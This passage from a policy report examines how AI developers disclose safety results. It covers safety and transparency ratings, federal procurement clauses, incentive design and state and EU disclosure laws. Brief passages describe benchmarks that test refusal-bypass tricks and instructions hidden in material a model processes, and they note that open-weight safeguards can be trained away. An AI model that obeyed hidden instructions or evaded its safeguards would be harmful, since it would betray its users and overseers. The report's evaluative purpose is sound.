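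Participation also fell, which a change of wording cannot directly explain. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. These percentages somewhat overstate the decline, because the researchers contacted more companies in 2025 and some of the added companies may never have been likely to agree. But only seven of the 14 companies that wrote a report in 2024 wrote one again in 2025.

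### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates AI developers on disclosure and other aspects of safety. The summer 2026 edition, its fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

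| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
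| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. One reviewer might care most about trials with human volunteers and another about outside testing, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. A company therefore can't tell exactly which indicator to improve to get a better grade. This makes the rating harder to game but also less useful as guidance.

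Letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. In an area graded by five reviewers, one reviewer grading OpenAI a single step higher would have raised its overall score by about 0.01. Two such changes would have been enough for a C+.

A bigger weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it can't check what companies tell it and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. A developer that tests carefully but says nothing gets a low grade, which is harsh but gives it a reason to disclose, while one that exaggerates its testing gets a good grade unless a journalist or whistleblower contradicts it. The institute does use news reports and outside benchmark results, and this year's survey asked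 companies about their financial and governance ties to the evaluators they named. These help a little, but most of the evidence on how a company tests its models still comes from that company.

### Credit for answering and for signing

Published safety test results come under risk assessment, and none of the ten indicators behind the information-sharing grade directly counts them, despite the grade's name. Two of the ten concern documents that set out how a model should behave. Five record voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signing the company commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

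Giving companies credit for answering the survey is defensible because the institute publishes the responses in full, and many of the questions cover whistleblowing policies and outside testing, which companies often describe vaguely. But a company then earns credit for cooperating with the organisation that grades it. The five companies that answered took the top five places, and one of them, Z.ai, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. The scores don't show whether answering raised the companies' grades or careful companies were simply more willing to answer.

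As a rough estimate, if a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 to the information-sharing score and about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have lifted xAI from an F to a D-, so xAI, which had answered the previous survey, could perhaps have avoided a failing grade by completing the new one. However, reviewers were free to give the survey much less weight, or none.

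The superintelligence statement is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A developer could support or oppose that prohibition regardless of how many test results it publishes. Endorsing the statement might show that a company takes the danger seriously, but the institute itself describes stated commitments as an unreliable proxy for safety practice, because it found that leaders' reassuring words at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what the companies did.

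### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which makes open models, told AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach. One or two indicators do fit open models badly. For instance, the institute credits companies that stop users from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, but a company that gives its model away has little power to do that. Readers still learn something true from the low mark, since anyone who downloads such a model can try to strip out its safeguards.

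Most of the institute's other criticisms are unrelated to openness. It recommended that Mistral publish a safety framework, engage with extreme risks and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Max Tegmark, its president, said the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting a response.

The Transparency Index is a useful comparison because openness tends to help companies' scores there. Based on its group averages, the mean score was about 50 for the five developers whose flagship models were open and about 35 for the other eight. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that advantage, as the other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Wan and colleagues didn't count Mistral's flagship as open, and Mistral finished in the bottom three. Mistral's objection might explain a few lost marks, but probably not last place.

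### SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Its four criteria are looking for risks systematically, turning vague statements about acceptable risk into measurable thresholds, putting safeguards in place and monitoring them, and making clear who is responsible and who oversees them.

The Future of Life Institute's section on frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI and draws on evidence from SaferAI, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Low grades from both organisations therefore shouldn't count as two independent findings. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, although neither company has published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek got an F, although it works under the same regulation and has no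 published framework either.

### Rating models by testing them

A rating organisation can avoid relying on companies' statements by running the tests itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, took this approach in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. The index scores how a model behaves and gives no credit for disclosure.

A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe and be useless. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the company therefore sends each model both harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It measures R, the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses, and C, the percentage of harmless ones that it answers, and combines them in an average that gives more weight to R. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

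S = wR + (1 − w)C, with w greater than ½

If w were ⅔, for example, a model that refused everything would score 67, one that answered everything would score 33, and one that got 90% right on both kinds of request would score 90. A developer that made its model refuse three more harmful requests in every hundred, but also five more harmless ones, would gain 2 points and lose 1.67. The weighting thus rewards some excess caution. That seems reasonable for the harms the index covers, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, which Artificial Analysis chose because almost everyone condemns them. It left out bias, manipulation and privacy for now, because the right response in those areas often depends on judgement or context.

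The index combines five evaluations, four of them public. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of more than 1,000 hostile prompts with a harmless counterpart. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident and then asks how to cause one, claiming it is for a training exercise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a test used mostly to check whether models wrongly refuse prompts that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth evaluation itself to test whether models still refuse when prompts use common tricks for getting around refusals.

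Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer runs there. It tests open-weight models on its own machines without a separate safety filter, because it wants to measure what a motivated attacker would face, and an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filter off. As a result, only the proprietary models' scores include the effect of filters, and an open-weight developer gets no credit for releasing a good filter with its model. An attacker could also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so even the unfiltered score may overstate how safe the model is.

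### Partners of the rating organisation

Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the list of risks that Artificial Analysis built into the index, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The index's other partners include AI21 Labs, Reflection AI and Scale AI. Several of these companies make their own models. The launch chart shows 26 of 56 models, but the list of partners doesn't establish whether any of the partners' models are among them. Artificial Analysis has tested partners' models for other purposes. In June 2026, it worked with Nvidia to measure the intelligence and speed of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra before release, for a different index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

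If the Safety Index includes partners' models, some companies will have helped define the harms on which it scores them. Either way, Scale AI, which makes the Fortress test, has trained Nvidia's Nemotron models to be safer in four of the risk areas on Nvidia and Microsoft's list. This training may well have made the models safer, and it is a normal way to use a benchmark. But as a result, a good Nemotron score on the Fortress part of the index would be weaker evidence of how the model handles dangers it was not trained for.

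Some evidence suggests that partnering with an evaluator doesn't guarantee a developer a good result. Gray Swan, an AI security company and another partner in the index, launched its own Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day, and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. One of its tests hides malicious instructions in material that a model has to process. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on this test, failing 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for developers, but says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest (Gray Swan, 2026).

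### Do ratings change what developers publish?

The best evidence that public ratings can lead developers to disclose more comes from the Transparency Index's second edition. In their 2024 reports, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that the researchers had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer earned about half of their points from new information. Companies also set up internal procedures for responding to the index. They wrote these reports because the researchers asked for them, and it is unlikely that all of this information would have come out in the same few months otherwise.

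The figure of 16.6 partly reflects the change of method, because in 2023 companies had no report in which to disclose new facts. The invitation to report may have influenced the companies more than the ranking did, and some might have answered the same questions for a researcher who had no plans to publish scores.

The new information that companies disclosed was mostly about the human labour behind training data, the computing power used in training, and usage policies. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create data, which probably did them little harm. None of these three topics covers the results of safety evaluations. A developer that wants more points will naturally start with the facts that harm it least, so the 2024 reports are good evidence that companies will answer questions, but they do little to show that a rating can get companies to publish an alarming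 test result.

The 2025 record is less encouraging, even after allowing for the harder indicators and the new companies. If companies strongly wanted to rank well, more of them should have kept writing reports, and AI21 Labs might have kept publishing figures it already knew how to produce. Disclosure may also have become riskier over the same period. Copyright lawsuits over training data have advanced, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A developer facing such a claim has an obvious reason to say less about its data, even if saying more would raise its score on an index.

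Five of the largest developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all landed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. This fits the earlier argument about costly disclosure. If last place brings bad publicity but first place brings little business, a company will publish only enough to stay off the bottom.

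This account is plausible, but it rests on little data. DeepSeek and Alibaba also finished in the middle group, and neither belongs to the Forum or had an earlier ranking to react to. Meta fell into the group, having ranked first in 2023 among the six companies scored in all three editions and now ranking last among them. A company could also finish in the middle group by answering whichever questions were convenient and ignoring its rank.

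A company's type of customer may affect its disclosure more than its rank in the index does. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) averaged about five times as many points as the other nine on the indicators about data, computing and other inputs. Business customers may demand this information, or these companies may have less to lose by revealing how they train their models.

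The Future of Life Institute's grades raise similar problems. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework. But it also notes that Meta and other companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the laws, rather than the grades, may have prompted the improvement. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if risks became too high, even though the institute was grading their safety frameworks.

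Neither rating can show what the same companies would have published if nobody had rated them. Companies choose whether to take part, so those that do may already have been inclined to disclose. New laws, lawsuits and changes to the indicators came in the same few years as the ratings, and there are too few companies to separate the effects. Researchers who run an index could learn more by keeping a core set of indicators the same each year. They could also write twice as many indicators as they need, randomly choose half to score, announce which ones, and track disclosure on both halves. If disclosure then rose only on the scored half, the rating would be the most likely reason.

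## Disclosure terms in government and commercial contracts

A developer with the lowest score in a public rating can still sell its models. Customers can require disclosure in their contracts, so that a developer loses money if it withholds its safety results. The US government has begun asking sellers of language models for system cards and test results, but mostly to check for political bias, and little of what it receives is likely to reach the public.

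### Four ways to reward disclosure

The simplest term makes disclosure a condition of eligibility, so a developer that won't hand over certain documents can't have the contract. The contracting officer, who signs the contract and can end it, usually judges compliance and often only has to check that the documents have arrived. A developer gains nothing by doing more than the condition requires, so if the buyer asks for "a system card", a thin one works as well as a detailed one.

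Buyers can also give points for disclosure when they compare bids. A panel judges the quality of the disclosure, so developers have a reason to supply more than the minimum, but a developer that refuses to disclose can make up the points elsewhere. Suppose a panel gives up to 60 points for technical quality, 30 for price and 10 for disclosure. The cheapest bid gets all 30 price points, and a bid that costs 1.5 times as much gets 20. Two developers each score 50 on quality. One discloses everything and bids $12 million, for a total of 80. The other discloses nothing and also gets 80, by bidding $8 million, a third less. If disclosure were worth only 2 points, it could have matched the first developer's score with a bid of $11.2 million.

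A performance fee is an extra payment for good reporting. An official or a board reviews the developer's reports every few months and decides how much of the fee the developer has earned. A developer that refuses to report loses the fee but keeps the contract and the basic price.

Many government contracts run for an initial period and then give the buyer options to extend them. If renewal depends on continued reporting, the contracting officer reviews the developer's record before each extension, and a developer that has stopped reporting loses the remaining years. This works only if switching to another model would cost the buyer less than the missing reports are worth to it. If switching would cost an agency $3 million and it values the reports at $1 million, it will renew anyway, and a developer that knows this can stop reporting. A right to export data in standard formats lowers the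 cost of switching, so it also helps enforce a reporting duty.

Under any of these terms, the developer may show its results to only one buyer, in confidence. This lowers the cost of disclosure because competitors and journalists don't see the results. In the earlier example of costly disclosure, a confidentiality clause that cut the cost from 0.1 to 0.02 would shrink the silent share from 20% to 4%. The additional results would reach the buyer but not the public or the rating organisations.

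### What the White House tells agencies to request

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies should buy AI, mainly to make buying easier. When the White House (2025) announced it, a senior official blamed bureaucracy and "outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. The memorandum also directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts (Mondaq, *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions*, 2026).

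OMB's director, Russell Vought, dealt with disclosure more directly in a second memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; and a way for users to complain about outputs, which can be a general inbox. Vought notes that the cards often include identified risks, safeguards and evaluation scores, but sets no minimum content for them.

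Agencies are supposed to use these documents to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral, as President Trump ordered in July 2025. An agency can also ask for the results and methods of the seller's bias tests, and benchmark scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty and accuracy. None of the listed tests measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A system card may well cover those dangers, but the memorandum doesn't tell the contracting officer to look for them.

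M-26-04 uses three of the four kinds of reward, leaving out a fee for good reporting. Under the memo, agencies should make the relevant terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. They may also count disclosures when comparing offers if they tell bidders in advance. Where practicable, they should add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them.

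A developer that already publishes a system card can probably meet the minimum without revealing anything new. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

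The Defense Department has since written standard contract language based on the memorandum. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that their model may have broken the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials can adapt the language to each purchase, so how much a developer must disclose will vary by official and product.

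### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which came closer to requiring disclosure about safety. After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a revised version on 28 September as a class deviation, which changes its own purchasing rules before any formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA says formal rulemaking will follow, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

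GSA dropped much of the language about political bias but kept several terms on disclosure and testing (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Clause in force since 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the government can request | System cards or an equivalent, methods of testing for bias, known limitations | Documentation and testing methods |
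| Changes that weaken safeguards | Contractor must report them within seven days | Contractor must report material changes within seven days |
| Tests by the government | At any time, with its own benchmarks, including on safety | Right to automated tests, including on safety |
| Political neutrality | Contractor must make commercial efforts to meet the "unbiased AI" principles | Contractor must make reasonable efforts to keep answers factual and objective |
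| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The duty to report weaker safeguards is closest to what a safety researcher would want. Under the March draft, the contractor had to describe the change, how it had evaluated it and any new limitations. For example, if a developer loosened a filter because the model was refusing harmless chemistry questions, the government would probably hear about it. However, the seven-day reporting period began when the contractor identified the change, so a contractor that never measured the effect of an update had little to report. A duty to publish has the same problem on a larger scale. The duty to report also covers only changes, so a model that starts with weak safeguards and keeps them would never trigger a notice.

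The right to run tests may be more useful, because the developer doesn't choose the questions. Under the March draft, the government could keep its benchmarks secret, which would make it hard for a developer to train a model to pass them. But the draft covered only the version that government users had. The results would be weak evidence of how a public version with different safeguards would behave, or of what either version could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. GSA could also decide whether to share the results with the contractor, and it promised not to release the contractor's confidential documents unless the law required it.

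Many sellers don't have the information the government wants. A software company that builds a product on somebody else's model may never have seen the model's evaluation results. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors are in this position and can't compel a developer to disclose. Vought had already conceded that when an agency buys through a reseller, what it learns depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

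The objection is reasonable, and it probably explains some of GSA's changes. The June draft did not require contractors to supply documents containing trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version requires contractors to use their best efforts to vet subcontractors. But if nobody in the supply chain has to obtain the results from the developer, agencies that buy through resellers will learn less than those that buy directly from the developer.

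A seller that refuses the clause could put all of its sales through the GSA Schedules at risk, including sales of products other than AI. The Schedules are GSA's long-term contracts with approved suppliers, and GSA plans to add the clause to them in a routine update. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), which discusses the earlier draft, says that suppliers have 60 days to accept such an update and that GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those that don't. The final clause also requires contractors to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), so it should be somewhat easier for an agency to leave a seller that breaks the terms.

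### Voluntary testing, and a proposal to require it

Contracting officers are unlikely to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but GSA has an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, which has that expertise. CAISI's testers could write the safety benchmarks that GSA's clause allows and tell contracting officers whether a system card's claims are believable.

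CAISI also has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. These aren't purchase contracts, so a developer that refuses to sign loses no sale. It does give up a free examination by people who know about classified threats, and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. Those benefits seem to have been enough for these five, but a developer that expects an embarrassing result has less reason to sign.

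Most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations haven't appeared as public reports. Late in 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, including results on biology and hacking. CAISI has also published tests of Chinese models, which it can download without anyone's agreement. Private testing can still make a model safer if the developer fixes what the testers find, but outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

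In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed making a safety review a condition of federal contracts. This would penalize developers for refusing a review. If government testers ran it, developers would also no longer choose the tests.

The condition would affect only developers that want to sell to the government, and perhaps only the models they sell to it. A developer could offer agencies a cautious model that passes review easily and sell the public a more capable one that nobody has reviewed. The government could prevent this by reviewing every major model a contractor releases, though some companies might then give up federal sales. The resellers' problem would also return, unless one review of a model covered everyone who sells products based on it.

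A review also takes time and skilled staff. If CAISI needed six weeks per model and could handle four models at once, it could review about 35 a year. That would be enough for the flagship models of a few large developers but not for all their variants. Agencies might have to wait for new models, and small developers might wait longest for reviews. CAISI could limit full reviews to the most capable models, but somebody would have to decide which models qualify before testing them.

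The objection about political pressure is harder to answer. In early 2026 the government banned Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Pentagon, as FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* recounts. Anthropic says the Pentagon wanted it to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. GSA's March draft similarly barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of a developer's own policies. The dispute concerned permitted uses, not evaluation results, but it shows how much power buyers have when they set conditions of eligibility. A government that can exclude a company for failing a safety review could use the review to punish a company it dislikes, or approve one it needs without proper scrutiny. Published criteria and a right of appeal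 would reduce that risk.

### Commercial buyers and insurers

Few contracts between companies are public, but GSA's clause should lead more of them to require some disclosure. Legal 500 advises contractors to rewrite their supplier agreements so that AI companies must tell them about incidents, system changes and modifications made for foreign governments. A large contractor may get those terms, but a small software company that pays for access by credit card probably has to accept whatever the developer offers.

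An insurer has a stronger reason than most customers to want accurate results, because it pays if the model fails. In 2025 Armilla began selling insurance through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty AI tools. It assesses a tool before insuring it, and the policy can pay if the tool later performs well below the assessed level. This gives the seller a reason to allow outside testing, though the results go to the insurer and the insured. The insurance concerns ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong answers. An insurer has much less reason to ask about biological weapons if its policy wouldn't cover an attack, and a serious attack could cause more damage than any insurer could pay for.

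### Paying by the report

These government terms mostly punish silence, and none pays a developer extra for reporting. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed the main danger of such a payment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured parts draws effort away from the rest. For instance, teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time on anything that isn't in the test.

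Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 staff-days. A standard evaluation report takes five days. The team can also search for dangers that nobody has thought to test for, and finds one per 50 days on average. The buyer can count reports, but it can't tell a day of careful searching from a day of doing nothing.

The first ten reports are worth $20,000 each to the buyer. The next ten, on less important questions, are worth $5,000 each. Learning about an unknown danger is worth $300,000. On fixed pay, the team has no financial reason to prefer writing reports or looking for unknown dangers, so suppose it splits its time equally between them. Then the buyer offers $10,000 per report on top of the fixed pay.

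| | Fixed pay | Extra $10,000 per report |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent on reports | 50 | 100 |
| Reports written | 10 | 20 |
| Days spent searching | 50 | 0 |
| Unknown dangers found, on average | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the buyer | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Extra fees paid | $0 | $200,000 |

The buyer pays $200,000 more and gets half as much value, but anyone who counted reports would conclude that disclosure had doubled. This is an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it.

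The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let f be the fee per report, so a day of report-writing earns f/5, and let g be what the buyer pays for a day of searching. If the team finds both kinds of work equally tiring, it will willingly do both only when

f/5 = g

The buyer can't pay for searching because it can't observe it, so g is zero. The fee f must then be zero too. Under these assumptions, the buyer does best by paying a fixed amount and relying on the team's conscientiousness, even though it could easily count the reports.

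Paying for each danger found would be an improvement, but bonuses would depend heavily on luck. If dangers turn up at random at a rate of one per 50 days, a team that searches for 50 days will find none about 37% of the time (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). That team would earn no bonus, while another could earn a large one for the same work. A team might also describe a minor fault as a serious danger to earn a bonus.

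Requiring reports as a condition of eligibility does less damage than paying a fee per report, as long as the list of required reports is short. If the buyer requires the ten most useful reports and pays nothing for more, the team still has 50 days for searching. If officials keep adding to the list until it has 20 reports, the searching stops, as it did under the fee. The content of the list also matters, because agencies that ask mainly for bias tests give a busy developer a reason to spend its time on them.

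Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. The developer could pay one group per report and another a fixed salary to search, provided managers don't move the searchers to report-writing whenever a deadline approaches. An outside buyer would find it hard to check whether managers were moving them.

### Award fees at the Defense Department

A buyer could have an official judge the team's work as a whole, including its searching, instead of counting reports. The Defense Department has long done something similar with award fees, which officials grant according to their own judgment of a contractor's performance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the results in a December 2005 report titled *DOD Has Paid Billions in Award and Incentive Fees Regardless of Acquisition Outcomes*.

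GAO estimated that the Defense Department had paid about $8 billion in award fees on the contracts it studied. The median contractor received 90% of the available fee. On the F-22 fighter programme, the contractor had earned about 91%, even though development costs had risen by nearly half and the schedule had slipped by more than two years. Officials often judged contractors on criteria such as responsiveness and management, so a contractor could score well on a failing programme. In about half of the award-fee contracts, officials also gave contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed.

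GAO criticized the department for having little evidence that the fees improved results. The high payments don't prove that the fees had no effect, since the contractors might have done even worse without them. But paying a fee is easier for an official than withholding it, because an official who withholds one has to defend the decision to an angry contractor that the department must keep working with. An agency that depends on one developer's model would be in much the same position.

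Congress told the Defense Department in 2006 to link award fees to outcomes. Federal purchasing rules issued from 2009 barred contractors from getting a second chance at fees they had failed to earn. The rules also allowed no award fee for unsatisfactory work and at most half the available fee for satisfactory work. GAO reported in 2009 that new guidance on award fees had led to better practices but that agencies weren't applying it consistently.

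Similar rules could work for a fee for safety reporting if the buyer decided in advance what a satisfactory report contains. For a virology test, that might include the number of attempts, the elicitation method, and results with and without safeguards. The open-ended search is harder to grade. An evaluator could read the team's logs and judge whether its failed attempts were sensible, but would need enough expertise to have done the search themselves.

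## Legal duties and legal protection for disclosure

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on what developers must report about their most powerful models. A developer that dislikes a buyer's disclosure terms can sell to someone else, but it can avoid these laws only by keeping its models out of the jurisdiction. The laws set fines for failing to report and for making misleading statements, and they protect some of the people and companies that report.

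### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the American laws. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must report safety results.

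When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can include these summaries in a system card. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control. The law therefore mostly doesn't cover tests for bias or privacy.

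SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary has to be. A court might reject "no significant uplift" as a summary of results, but no clause requires developers to report the score, the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote the state's RAISE Act to match it closely. The bill also lets a state office consider further reporting rules, which could eventually set minimum contents for a summary. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the summaries in a machine-readable format and adds a yearly outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

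The EU AI Act covers more models but requires less public disclosure. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test such a model, document the methods and results, and give the documents to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how to do this. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model with test results and random samples of the model's answers, so the regulator can judge some of the evidence for itself.

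| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation information due | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same, in machine-readable form | Act: test methods and results; Code: a detailed report on each model |
| Who receives it | The public; the state emergency office for risks from internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use | The public; the state emergency agency for internal use | The AI Office |
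| What the public sees | Release summaries | Release summaries | Release summaries and a redacted audit report | Under the Code, a summary where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Same as California | Same as California | From the public summary: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
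| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission fines from 2 August 2026 |

The Illinois clause on release summaries has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from 2027, a year before developers must have the safety framework on which the summaries are based. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have such a framework.

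### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, and the public may never hear about the risks of that use. All three states require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule, while New York requires its office to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws, which should make developers more willing to be frank.

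*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that governments need more of this information, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased and may run with fewer safeguards. It also criticises limits on what states can pass on. New York's office may send the summaries to other parts of government, but California's law gives that permission only for incident and whistleblower reports.

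Arnold and Llerena point out that the phrase "any assessment" also gives companies a reason to test less, unless a rule specifies how thorough assessments must be. State law limits this somewhat, because a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it assesses risks, and then follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

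### The price of silence

The American fines are small for companies this size. New York's legislature originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. If a developer withheld results for five models and each counted as one violation, it would face at most $5 million in California and $13 million in New York.

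Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover expects an alarming result to cost it $5 million in sales. A $1 million fine won't persuade it to publish, even if it is certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million, so the expected fine exceeds the lost sales if the chance of paying that maximum is above one in 60. But real fines may be far below the maximum, and the EU penalty mostly applies to hiding results from the regulator, the AI Office, so a developer can comply and still tell the public very little.

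In America, the fines may deter developers less than the other consequences of a lawsuit. A suit by a state attorney general would attract press coverage and could expose internal documents, and a developer that sells to governments has more than a million dollars to lose. But in all three states, the penalty for withholding or misreporting safety results applies only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under these laws.

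### Misleading statements

All three state laws forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. An attorney general could argue that the invented developer's statement of "no significant uplift", though literally true, was materially misleading because the developer's own rule didn't let it rule out meaningful help to a novice.

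The laws exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. This seems right, because methods for eliciting a model's capabilities improve. A developer might honestly report that a model scored 31%, and outsiders with better tools might get 45% from it a year later. If that exposed the developer to a fine, its lawyers would tell it to publish fewer numbers. The exemption shouldn't protect a developer that already had the 45% result when it reported 31%, but someone has to tell the attorney general that the result existed.

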